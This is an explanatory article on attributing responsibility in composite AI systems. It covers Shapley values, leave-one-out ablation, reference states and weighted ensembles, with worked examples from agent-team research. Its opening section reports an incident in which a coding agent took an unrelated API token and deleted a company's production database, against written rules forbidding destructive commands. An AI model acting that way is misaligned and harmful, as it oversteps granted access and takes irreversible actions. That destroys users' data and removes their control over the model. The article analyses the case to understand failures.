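# Attributing behavior in composite AI systems built from many models and tools

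## Composite systems and the problem of dividing responsibility

A composite AI system is one whose output depends on several models, tools or rules that its builders could each change separately. These parts are called components, and examples include a model in a given role, a search tool, a prompt, a router and a checker. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey of ways to tune these systems, calls them "compound AI systems" and notes that researchers often use the term interchangeably with "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program". Attribution means dividing responsibility for an output, good or bad, among the system's components. Much of the mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how people who produce something together might share the proceeds.

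On April 24, 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms, lost its production database in nine seconds. The company was using Cursor, a coding tool that lets a language model edit files and run commands, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the agent ran into a credential problem while working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers do not use. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. For that it needed an API token, a string of characters that proves the caller has permission to act. It found one in an unrelated file and, with a single command, deleted the storage that held the live database.

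After an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production data, the company's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor, Railway and the backups had all failed. The agent broke written rules against destructive commands. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletion. Railway's API required no confirmation, and the backups were in the same volume as the data. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, overlaps with much of this. The token had access to the whole account, and the API deleted data immediately, while Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to narrow the token's permissions, but according to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed and the steps for creating a token did not make the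 right choice obvious. Railway later recovered the data. Crane admitted to one mistake, "having a production key on our computer", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026).

Any one of four changes would probably have saved the database: a model that stopped to ask, a tool that blocked the command, a token limited to domains, or an API with a delay. Considered alone, each component accounts for the whole loss. Since there was only one loss, the four contributions can't be added together as shares of it.

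The component that users see may also have nothing wrong with it. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. On March 26, it shipped a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. On April 16, it added a prompt line limiting the length of replies, which hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes". The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one vague decline.

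### Forms of composition

In a pipeline, each stage works on what the stage before it produced. The developer Simon Willison, summarising Anthropic's guide to building agents, gives the example of one model call that writes a document and a second that translates it. If the translation contains a false claim, the first call may have introduced it and the second may have translated it correctly.

An ensemble puts the same question to several models and combines their answers, for instance by voting or averaging. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a common version in which a designer makes many copies of one model, gives them different prompts or tools, and aggregates their outputs. Members of an ensemble can often replace one another, which greatly affects how credit divides among them.

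A router chooses which model handles a request, typically sending easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. The models it passes over contribute nothing to the answer, but the router's choice may determine whether the answer is good. The candidate models can come from several developers. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes Amazon's coding product Kiro as connecting to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as to GLM, Qwen, DeepSeek and MiniMax.

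An agent scaffold, such as Cursor or Claude Code, is the code, prompts and tools around a model that let it act in several steps. The order of those steps is not fixed beforehand. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes what it calls compound AI, where the practitioner specifies which component processes what and when, from agentic AI, where the workflow emerges at runtime from the model's planning. For attribution, this means that nobody can list an agent's steps until the run is over. No diagram of PocketOS's setup, for example, would have shown a path from the staging task to the production volume.

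*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes four kinds of agent teams. In independent teams, the members work without communicating, and a final step merges their results. In centralized teams, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and collects the findings. In decentralized teams, the members debate in rounds. Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let the workers talk to each other. A team with an orchestrator differs from an ensemble, although both use many models to produce one answer. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the agents under an orchestrator do different subtasks, so they are not backups for one another, and the final result needs all of them to succeed.

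Most deployed systems mix these forms. A scaffold may call a router, which picks a model, which starts a team.

### Four questions that share the word "responsibility"

People who ask which component was responsible may want to know quite different things.

People who ask what a component is responsible for may be asking about its contribution to performance, which is how much better or worse the system does, on average over many tasks, because the component is in it. The answer is a number that holds only for a given set of tasks and a given way of scoring them. A company deciding which model to pay for wants this number.

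Or they may be asking what caused one event. Average performance is then irrelevant, and what matters is whether this model or this token made the difference between keeping and losing the database on April 24. A component can do very well on average and still cause a disaster. Crane insists that PocketOS had bought the best model on the market, and he may be right, but that has no bearing on what the model did that Friday.

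Blaming someone requires showing that they did what they ought not to have done and could have known better, as well as that they caused the harm. When Crane writes that he had no idea the domain token could delete volumes, he is denying that he should have known, which is compatible with the stored token being one of the causes. Measuring outcomes cannot settle whether he should have known. It is also unclear whether a model can be blamed at all. When Crane asked the agent to explain, it produced a text listing the rules it had broken, which many headlines called a confession. Live Science cautions that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of what they do. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Fortune (2026) on other incidents, thinks phrases like "going rogue" make these systems harder to control.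 Fortune adds its own concern that human responsibility fades once the public believes that agents act autonomously.

Legal duty, finally, is what a contract, a statute or a court requires of a person or a company. Tokens and prompts have no legal duties, so even a perfect division of responsibility among components would not settle how to divide it among Anthropic, Cursor's maker, Railway and PocketOS. That depends on who controlled which component and what they had promised. A contract can require a company to pay compensation for a component that made little difference, or exempt it from paying for one that made a large difference. Crane wrote the day after the loss that he had contacted legal counsel.

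Formal attribution methods address contribution and causation. Their results can serve as evidence about blame and duty, but deciding either also requires a standard of conduct or law that the methods do not provide.

### Coalitions and marginal contributions

Game theorists start by imagining the system with some of its components missing. Write N for the full set of n components. A coalition S is any subset of N whose members count as present, while the rest are absent or replaced. The value function v(S) is the measured outcome when exactly the components in S are present, with v = 0 for the empty coalition. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents That Matter*, spell this out for teams of language-model agents:

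v(S) = E[ G(τ) ]

Here τ is the transcript of a run with only the agents in S, G is a score computed from that transcript, and E is the average over tasks and over the randomness of the models. The score can be task success, but it can equally be the failure rate or the number of tokens used, so the same machinery divides credit, harm or cost. For a single event v is simply 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. (What "absent" should mean for a component such as an orchestrator, without which nothing runs, is a real difficulty and changes the numbers.)

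The marginal contribution of component i to a coalition S that does not contain it is

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

that is, the change in outcome when i joins. One component has many marginal contributions, one for each coalition it could join. The simplest rule for attribution picks just one of them, the contribution to everybody else:

leave-one-out(i) = v(N) − v(N without i)

Engineers routinely use ablation, which means removing one component at a time and measuring how the system's behavior changes. When Anthropic investigated Claude Code, it removed lines from the system prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, which led the company to withdraw the length limit. For a system with n components, the method needs only n + 1 measurements, one for the full system and one for each removal.

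Leave-one-out scores, though, can add up to more or less than the total being divided. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, consider a game in which v(N) = 1 and every smaller coalition is worth 0. Each player's leave-one-out score is 1, so the scores of the n players add up to n, although there is only 1 to share. The PocketOS deletion was close to this game. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates its definitions with a three-player example in which the scores add up to too little. The players are worth 7, 11 and 14 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Leave-one-out gives them 2, 4 and 7, which leaves 12 of the 25 units unassigned. This happens because the players partly duplicate each other's work, so when one is removed,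 the others make up for part of the loss.

### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley's solution was to use all the marginal contributions and average them. Imagine the components joining one at a time, in random order, every order being equally likely. Each component receives whatever it adds at the moment it joins. Its Shapley value is the average of that amount over all n! orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Collecting the orders in which the same set S comes before i gives the usual formula:

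φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i, and |S| is the number of members in S. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S join before i. They can join in |S|! orders, and those that join after i can do so in (n − |S| − 1)! orders.

In the three-player example, the order 1, 2, 3 yields contributions of 7 for player 1, 11 for player 2 and 7 for player 3. The order 3, 2, 1 yields 2 for player 1, 9 for player 2 and 14 for player 3. Over all six orders, the averages are about 5.33, 8.33 and 11.33, which add up to v(N) = 25. The averages always add up to v(N) because the contributions in each order are the successive steps from v = 0 to v(N).

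Averaging over orders may look arbitrary. The main argument for it is a theorem that Shapley proved in 1953, which derives the same formula from four requirements, or axioms, on how shares should behave:

- Efficiency: the shares add up exactly to v(N), the total being divided.
- Symmetry: two components with identical marginal contributions to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
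- Null player: a component that never changes the value of any coalition gets zero.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, as when a total score is the sum of scores on two sets of tasks, each component's share in it is the sum of its shares in the two.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, so anyone who wants a different division has to give up at least one. (Counts of the axioms vary. Sobolev's *Shapley value* gives Shapley's original list of three, in which efficiency includes the null-player condition.) The theorem does not address whether all four are reasonable demands when the "players" are parts of a machine that someone must oversee.

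### A planner and two search tools

A small example shows how far two sensible rules for dividing responsibility can diverge. A system has a planner A and two interchangeable search tools, B1 and B2. The output occurs (v = 1) if the planner and at least one tool are present; otherwise v = 0. The arithmetic is the same whether the output is a correct answer or a leaked password.

With three components there are six orders of joining. In each of them exactly one component turns the value from 0 to 1.

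| Order of joining | A adds | B1 adds | B2 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1, B2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A, B2, B1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, A, B2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B1, B2, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, A, B1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2, B1, A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The planner completes the output whenever at least one tool comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. A tool completes the output only if it comes after the planner and before the other tool.

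Leave-one-out gives different scores. Removing A prevents the output, so A scores 1. After removing B1, the planner uses B2 and the output still occurs, so B1 scores 0. B2 scores 0 for the same reason.

Shapley analyzed the same game in 1967 using gloves. One trader owns a left glove, two traders own a right glove each, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the left glove gets 2/3 of the dollar and the others get 1/6 each. Shapley compared this with a competitive market, where the price of whatever is in oversupply falls to zero. Leave-one-out likewise assigns zero to the two tools. Shapley gave the surplus side a share because it has some bargaining power. With several traders on each side and one right glove too many, for example, the owners of right gloves could make them scarce by getting two owners to withdraw. Search tools cannot do that, so in an AI system the 1/6 needs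 some other justification.

The most natural explanation for the difference is that the two measures assume different circumstances. Leave-one-out measures what a tool adds to the current system, where the other tool is working. The Shapley value measures what it adds on average across systems in which other components may be missing, including some where it is the planner's only search tool. An engineer who wants to know whether B1 can be removed without changing anything else needs the leave-one-out score of 0. The Shapley value of 1/6 is more useful for judging whether search matters to this output and how much credit to give each tool. Judged by leave-one-out alone, search seems not to matter, but removing both tools stops the output.

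The axioms show more exactly where the disagreement lies. Leave-one-out satisfies symmetry, the null-player axiom and additivity. It breaks only efficiency, though here it appears to satisfy that too, since 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. This is a coincidence, as we can see by splitting the game into simpler ones. Take a game worth 1 when A and B1 are both present, add a game worth 1 when A and B2 are both present, and subtract a game worth 1 only when all three are present. The result is the planner game, because when all three are present the value is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

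In the game that needs A and B1, B2 is a null player and gets 0, while A and B1 are symmetric and must share a total of 1, so each gets 1/2. The game that needs A and B2 works the same way. In the game that needs all three, each gets 1/3. By additivity, A must then get 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and each tool must get 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. Under leave-one-out, every component that a game needs gets a full 1, so the shares total 2 in each two-component game and 3 in the other, although each game is worth only 1. A ends up with 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 and each tool with 1 − 1 = 0. These shares add up to the correct total because 2 + 2 − 3 happens to equal 1.

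Working systems also have this kind of redundancy. Lu and colleagues tested teams of five role-playing agents, some with an added orchestrator, on WorkBench, a benchmark of office tasks. Two of the five agents had the same role, handling customer records and email, and adding the second did not improve performance. Leave-one-out gave most of the agents scores near zero, while the Shapley value included their contributions to smaller teams. The rank correlation between the two methods, which would be 1 if they ordered the agents identically, fell to between 0.10 and 0.50.

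A component's leave-one-out score of zero can also change when another component is removed. Suppose the owner of the planner system sees the two zeros and removes B1 to save money. The output still occurs, but B2's leave-one-out score is now 1 and its Shapley value is 1/2, though nothing about B2 has changed.

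## What it means to take a component away

The planner example assumed that a system without its planner produces nothing. Suppose instead that the owner replaces the planner with a cheaper model that finds the answer half the time whenever it has a search tool. Averaging over the same six orders now gives each of the three components 1/3, whereas before the planner got 2/3 and each tool 1/6. If the cheaper model is as good as the original, the planner gets 0 and each tool 1/2. The results differ only because "absent" means something different in each calculation; the system and the averaging rule are the same.

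The intervention protocol defines what it means for a component to be absent. Computing each player's share requires first choosing this protocol, the list of players and the outcome to measure. According to *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026), a study of the software that organizes a model's work, an evaluation of a component should state what the component changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it consumes. Resources are easy to forget, but removing an agent also frees the tokens it would have used, and the remaining agents might have performed better with those tokens.

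### Reference states

Lu and colleagues make the protocol an explicit part of the formula. They give every agent i a reference state b(i), which is the condition the agent is in after somebody has intervened on it. Write C for the set of agents in their reference states, while all others work as usual, and u(C) for the average score of runs in that condition. The share of agent i is

φ(i) = Σ w(C) × [ u(C ∪ {i}) − u(C) ]

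The sum runs over every C that excludes i. The averaging rule determines the weights w(C), such as Shapley's weights or, for leave-one-out, a weight of 1 on the empty set. The signs flip because C lists the agents that have changed rather than the ones present. A negative share means the intervention makes the system worse, so under deletion the planner's 2/3 becomes −2/3.

With Shapley weights, the shares add up to the effect of putting every agent in its reference state at once, so the choice of reference state also determines the total. Deleting every agent eliminates all of the system's performance, and the shares add up to that full amount. Giving every agent a slightly weaker model may lower performance by only three percentage points, in which case the shares add up to three points.

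The list of players needs the same care. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillShapley*, divide credit among the steps of a skill, a file of written instructions that an agent loads for one kind of task. A coalition is the same file with some steps cut and the rest in their original order. They never cut the header, because the agent needs it to find and load the file, so the header gets no credit even though every step depends on it. The choice of outcome also matters. Lu and colleagues found that the ranking of agents in a medical team nearly reversed when they scored ethics instead of diagnostic accuracy.

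### Deleting tools and instructions

Deletion is the protocol closest to a player's absence in game theory. It suits parts that a system can run without. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested a scaffold with five such parts: an instruction to plan, a tool interface, a memory, a format for step-by-step reasoning and a prompt to reflect after each step. Liu ran all 32 subsets on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the tool interface had a Shapley value of +0.177, with task performance scored from 0 to 1. The values for the other parts were +0.028 for reasoning, +0.004 for reflection, −0.016 for memory and −0.029 for planning, so on average the model answered better without the instruction to plan. On grade-school arithmetic, reflection rose to +0.065 and memory became slightly positive. Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger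 model, did about as well on HotpotQA with tools alone as with all five parts, so adding the other four together made little difference.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) treats an agent's tools as the players. The method runs the agent on one prompt with all its tools, then with various subsets. It converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A subset's value is the cosine similarity between its reply's embedding and that of the reply with all tools. For eight tools, which have 256 subsets, AgentSHAP tests every subset that omits a single tool and a random sample of the others, for a total of about 130 runs.

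Horovicz tried this with GPT-4o mini and eight tools from the benchmark API-Bank, including a calculator, a stock-price lookup and a Wikipedia search. The scores were stable, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.945 between repeated runs. When Horovicz added four irrelevant tools, such as an alarm and a music player, to three useful ones, the expected tool's score averaged 0.53 and the irrelevant tools' scores averaged 0.07. The expected tool scored highest on six of seven prompts. Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced similarity to the original reply by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.

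That last comparison is weaker than it looks, since it uses much the same quantity that produced the scores. A bigger limitation is that AgentSHAP measures how much a tool changed the reply, not whether the reply was right, so a search tool that supplied a false figure would get a high score for it. One test task was to compute (5+6)×3, and the calculator scored between 0.74 and 0.98, though GPT-4o mini can surely do that sum unaided. The score presumably reflects how differently the reply reads without the tool. Such scores are useful for tracing where a reply came from, but they're a poor basis for deciding which tools to keep.

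### Teams that cannot run

Deleting a component is a problem when the system can't run without it. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) encountered this in *HiveMind* with a stock-trading system of seven agents. Three analysts read market data, three other agents turn the analyses into optimistic, pessimistic and neutral outlooks, and a trader decides. A coalition, or subset of the agents, can run only if it contains the trader, at least one analyst and a path of agents connecting them. Of the 128 coalitions, 49 meet these conditions, and Xia and colleagues give the other 79 a value of zero without running them.

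Scoring a team that cannot run as zero makes sense when the outcome is task success, because such a team solves nothing. But HiveMind uses the Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above that of a risk-free investment by the volatility of the returns. This ratio can be negative. The seven agents with their original prompts had a ratio of −2.78 when trading Nvidia shares in early 2025. A team with no trader, scored at zero, therefore beats the full team, and the agents whose addition makes trading possible are blamed for the loss.

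Even where zero is the right score, it favors whichever component all the others need. Suppose a system has an orchestrator and any number of workers, and each worker adds a fixed amount to the result if the orchestrator is there and nothing otherwise. Each amount requires both the worker and the orchestrator, so by symmetry they split the credit for it equally. The orchestrator therefore gets half of the total credit, even if it only passes on messages that the cheapest model could have passed on.

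Lu and colleagues warn that scoring such teams zero can confuse what an agent contributes to the task with its role in keeping the system running. Their own results support this. They built teams of four or five workers on four benchmarks, using GPT-5.4 for every agent and the four team forms described earlier (independent, decentralized, centralized and hybrid). In every team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator had the most negative share under deletion, between −0.16 and −0.34. When the researchers kept its role and only swapped its model for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same developer, its share was between −0.04 and +0.03, so these teams needed an orchestrator but the choice between the two models hardly mattered.

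The workers' shares also depended on which tools each one had. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, deleting the agent called the Coder gave shares of −0.62 and −0.64 in the two team forms without an orchestrator. Only the Coder had a tool for writing the solution, so every team without it could only score zero. *Agent That Matters* reports a similar pattern in MetaGPT, a system that gives models the jobs of a software company. The Product Manager is a "dominant veto player", meaning that a team achieves almost nothing without it, while the QA Engineer makes little difference or does harm. A role may have this kind of veto more because of its position in the workflow than because of the quality of its work.

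One workaround is to keep the orchestrator in place, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues did with the header, and divide the remaining value among the other components. This gives usable numbers for the workers but none for the orchestrator.

### Imagined removal

Rerunning a team once for each agent removed takes a lot of computation, so some researchers instead ask a model what would have happened without that agent. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced this shortcut for debates, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After the last round, a prompt asks the agents to rethink the question while disregarding one named agent's answer, which takes one extra round rather than a whole new debate.

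In tests with GPT-3.5 and a weaker model, Baichuan2-7B, the shortcut predicted the direction of change in six of nine settings when the absent agent was a strong one. One of the misses was a three-agent debate on school mathematics. Accuracy was 76.1% with all three agents, 75.7% after actually removing a strong agent, and 81.1% when the others were told to answer as if it were absent. The shortcut may fail partly because, by the last round, the other agents have already revised their answers in response to the one they are supposed to ignore.

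Lu and colleagues used judge models to estimate how well a team would have done without certain agents, and checked the estimates against real runs for every coalition. They measured agreement by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates no better than assigning every team the average score, and negative for anything worse. In centralized teams on PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting tasks in Minecraft, the four judges got −11.9, −15.6, −21.5 and −39.5. GPT-5.4, the most capable OpenAI model among them, got the lowest score. On individual PlanCraft tasks, the judges were wrong in 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed.

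R² penalizes that kind of error heavily, and the judge did better at ranking. In the same centralized teams, the rank correlation between judged and real values was 0.67 to 0.80, not far below the 0.76 to 0.86 that Lu and colleagues got by repeating the real deletions. The judge's errors varied across teams, so they did not fully cancel in the differences used to calculate shares, as a uniform overrating would have. Over all benchmarks, the median share, ignoring signs, was almost twice as large with imagined removal as with real deletion (0.048 against 0.026), and orchestrators' shares were especially inflated. In PlanCraft's hybrid teams, even the rank correlation was close to zero.

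Judges seem to do better when the answer is more obvious. For independent teams on LiveCodeBench, where a judge only has to notice whether the Coder is present, R² was 0.79 to 0.96. For centralized teams on BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of research questions over a fixed set of documents, it ranged from −1.20 to 0.69 depending on the judge. Giving the judge a rubric, having it revise its first estimate or letting it vote over three estimates did not reliably improve the results. The method is attractive because it is cheap. Judging all the PlanCraft coalitions cost about $7 for an average team form, while running them cost about $264. It could be used to choose agents for a real test, but the shares it estimates are not safe to use.

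### Replacing the model

If a weaker model takes over a role instead of leaving it empty, every coalition can run. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, built their method ShapleyFlow on this. Their workflow has four roles. Planning breaks the task into subtasks, reasoning works out the next step, action turns it into a command, and reflection analyzes what went wrong. At the baseline, the small model Llama 3 8B fills all four. Upgrading any subset of the roles to a stronger model gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations, and the value of a subset is

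v(S) = success with the roles in S upgraded − success at the baseline

so the empty coalition is worth 0 by definition. Yang and colleagues ran all 16 configurations for each of nine models on CapaBench, their benchmark of more than 1,500 tasks in seven domains, from online shopping to theorem proving. The models are old, and nobody would choose among Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo today. The method, though, works with any models.

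The reported figures are consistent with the efficiency axiom. In operating-system tasks, upgrading every role to Claude 3.5 raised success from 0.98% to 60.78%, a gain of 0.598. The shares were 0.078 for planning, 0.458 for reasoning, 0.071 for action and −0.008 for reflection. They add up to 0.599, which matches the gain apart from rounding.

For algebra problems, Yang and colleagues give the success rates of all 16 Claude configurations, so we can work out a share by hand. This is the calculation for planning:

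| Roles already upgraded | Success before (%) | After upgrading planning (%) | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 18.4 | −3.2 | 1/4 |
| Reasoning | 38.0 | 42.0 | +4.0 | 1/12 |
| Action | 58.8 | 63.2 | +4.4 | 1/12 |
| Reflection | 21.6 | 21.2 | −0.4 | 1/12 |
| Reasoning, action | 69.6 | 78.0 | +8.4 | 1/12 |
| Reasoning, reflection | 38.8 | 41.6 | +2.8 | 1/12 |
| Action, reflection | 62.0 | 64.8 | +2.8 | 1/12 |
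| All three | 80.0 | 84.4 | +4.4 | 1/4 |

The weighted average for planning is 2.1 percentage points. The same procedure gives 17.7 for reasoning, 39.8 for action and 3.1 for reflection, and the four add up to the full gain of 62.8 before rounding. Claude's plans lowered success when Llama carried them out, so a team that tested the planning upgrade alone would have dropped it. The plans helped most when Claude also did the reasoning and the acting.

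Every configuration had a planner, so planning's small share of 2.1 points is the gain from replacing Llama's plans with Claude's. It does not show that the workflow could do without a plan. If the replacement is worse than the baseline, the shares turn negative. On ticket ordering, using the larger Llama 3 70B in all four roles reduced success from 19.94% to 1.59%, and its share for action was −0.275.

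The shares therefore depend on the baseline. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the baseline in the robot-coordination tasks, the only domain where they tried this, the sizes of the shares shifted, but about 85% of the pairwise rankings between models stayed the same. Lu and colleagues tried five substitutes in PlanCraft teams that normally ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The ranking of the agents varied with the substitute, particularly near the bottom. The smallest substitute, Llama 3.2 3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like deleting the agent.

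Yang and colleagues also use the shares to recommend a mixture, giving each role to the model with the highest share for it. The mixture did at least as well as the best single model in six of the seven domains. The exception was mathematics, where the mixture solved 83.8% of the problems and Qwen 2.5 32B alone solved 86.6%. The mathematics mixture used Doubao for planning, Claude 3.5 for reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo for action and GPT-4o mini for reflection. The games behind the shares combine only one model at a time with the baseline, so they don't test how well Doubao's plans work with GPT-4 Turbo.

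### Matching the protocol to the planned change

In the fourth protocol that Lu and colleagues study, the reference state is an improved version of the agent. Each agent keeps its model and tools but gets a better prompt, which the researchers produced with GEPA, a program that has a model reflect on failures and rewrite the instructions. A positive share means that the new prompt helps, so the shares measure room for improvement. The LiveCodeBench Coder was dominant under deletion, but its new prompt added only 0.02 to 0.03.

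To compare the protocols, Lu and colleagues calculated how concentrated the shares are. They ignored the signs, scaled the shares to add up to 1 and took the normalized entropy, which is 1 when all agents have equal shares and 0 when one agent has everything. These are the results for Shapley values on PlanCraft:

| Protocol | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
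| Deletion | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Imagined removal | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Model replacement | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Prompt optimization | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

In teams with an orchestrator, deletion concentrates the shares on a few agents, while replacement and prompt optimization spread them more evenly. Without an orchestrator this contrast disappears, and in decentralized teams replacement gives the most concentrated shares of all. Some of the evenness under replacement may be noise, since the shares are small and random errors tend to affect all agents alike. Ignoring signs, the median share under replacement was 0.012 across all benchmarks, or about one task in the hundred that Lu and colleagues used for attribution.

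These differences matter to anyone who uses shares to decide what to change. HiveMind rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest Shapley value under deletion, on the assumption that the agent that contributes least would gain the most from a better prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this on 200 tasks per benchmark that they had not used for attribution. They gave one agent in each team its optimized prompt and varied only how they chose the agent. Average success across benchmarks and team forms was 44.2% with HiveMind's deletion-based choice, 48.0% with leave-one-out under prompt optimization, and 49.1% with the Shapley value under prompt optimization.

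The matched protocols won, as expected, since they rank agents by the same change that is later made. They require an optimized prompt for every agent before ranking can begin, and by then an engineer might as well install them all, although more new prompts did not always help. On LiveCodeBench, optimizing the top two agents gave 69.8% success and used 16% fewer tokens than optimizing all four, which gave 69.3%. The matched protocols' advantage over deletion-based selection was largest on WorkBench, where the first optimized prompt added 11 points instead of 4. It was small and inconsistent on BrowseComp-Plus, where better prompts generally helped the teams less.

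## Weighted averaging, and the interactions it misses

One simple way to divide responsibility among models whose outputs are averaged is to use their weights. If a bank scores loan applicants by adding 0.7 times one model's output to 0.3 times another's, this method assigns the first model 70% of the responsibility for every score. It takes little work because nobody has to remove a model or rerun anything.

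People use such weights for two purposes. The first is to explain why an applicant got a certain score. An analyst works out how much income, age and other inputs moved each model's output, then averages these explanations by the models' weights. This is correct whenever the final score is a weighted average of the models' outputs. The second is to work out how much each model contributed to the score. Some analysts treat each weight as that model's share, but the correct formula needs one more quantity, a baseline.

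### When the weights work

Write f(m) for the output of model m in a particular case and w(m) for its weight, so that the system's output is

f = Σ w(m) f(m)

As the intervention protocol, let an absent model keep its weight but return a fixed baseline output b(m), for example its average over all applicants. Let v(S) be the output when the models in S work normally, minus the output when every model is at its baseline. The models outside S add the same amount to both outputs, so their terms cancel, which leaves

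v(S) = Σ w(m) [ f(m) − b(m) ]

summed over the models in S. A model that joins a coalition therefore adds w(m) [ f(m) − b(m) ], whichever models are already there. The average of identical numbers is that same number, so this is the model's Shapley value. It is also the model's leave-one-out score, and the shares add up to the full difference from the baseline.

Suppose the bank's two models give an applicant 0.9 and 0.1, and both baselines are 0.5. The combined score is 0.66. The first model's share is 0.7 × 0.4 = +0.28 and the second's is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12, which add up to the 0.16 rise from the baseline. Treating the weights as shares would credit the second model with 30% of the rise, even though that model lowered the score. The shares are proportional to the weights only if all the models differ from their baselines by the same amount in the same direction.

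Explanations by input feature combine in the same way. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, computes Shapley values with the input features as the players. Pala and García-Cuesta (2024), in *Combination of Weak Learners eXplanations to Improve Random Forest eXplicability Robustness*, use the fact that these values are linear. Averaging the SHAP explanations of the decision trees in a random forest gives the same result as explaining the forest's averaged output directly. For the loan applicant, suppose that income moved the first model's output by +0.5 and age by −0.1, while the second model's output moved by −0.1 and −0.3. After weighting, the same rise of 0.16 can be read by model or by feature:

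| | Income | Age | Total for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model (weight 0.7) | +0.35 | −0.07 | +0.28 |
| Second model (weight 0.3) | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.12 |
| Total for the feature | +0.32 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

Pala and García-Cuesta then average explanations from only the trees that agree with the forest's final label, and report that this makes the explanations change less when the input changes slightly. But the averaged explanations no longer account for the forest's output. If the bank approves every score above 0.5, only the first model agrees with the decision, and its explanation (+0.5 and −0.1) adds up to 0.4 instead of 0.16.

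The choice of baseline matters here as much as in the previous section. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) explains a predicted risk of death for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex mattered a lot when he was compared with the general population, but when he was compared with other older men, his sex made no difference and his physical activity mattered much more. Similarly, if the bank's second model gives nearly every applicant 0.1, its share of this applicant's score is −0.12 against a baseline of 0.5, but 0 against its own average of 0.1. The baseline of 0.5 measures how far the model's score is from undecided, while the average measures how unusual the score is for that model.

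Many engineers would instead remove a model by dropping it and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1. The first model alone then gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the score with no models is still 0.5, the first model adds 0.40 when it joins first and 0.56 when it joins second, for a Shapley value of +0.48. The second model gets −0.32. The total is still 0.16, but a model's contribution now depends on which other models are present, even though the ensemble has not changed.

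### Votes, routers and learned combiners

Many ensembles produce a decision instead of an average. Suppose three models have 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a system flags a payment as fraud if models with at least 51 votes in total call it fraud. In this case, all three do. No model reaches 51 votes alone, but any two do. The three are therefore interchangeable, and each has a Shapley value of 1/3, although one holds only 2% of the votes. Leave-one-out gives each model zero, because the other two have enough votes to flag the payment without it.

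If the bank raises the quota to 52 without changing the weights, the small model and one large model can no longer meet the quota together. The small model becomes a null player and gets 0, while the large models get 1/2 each.

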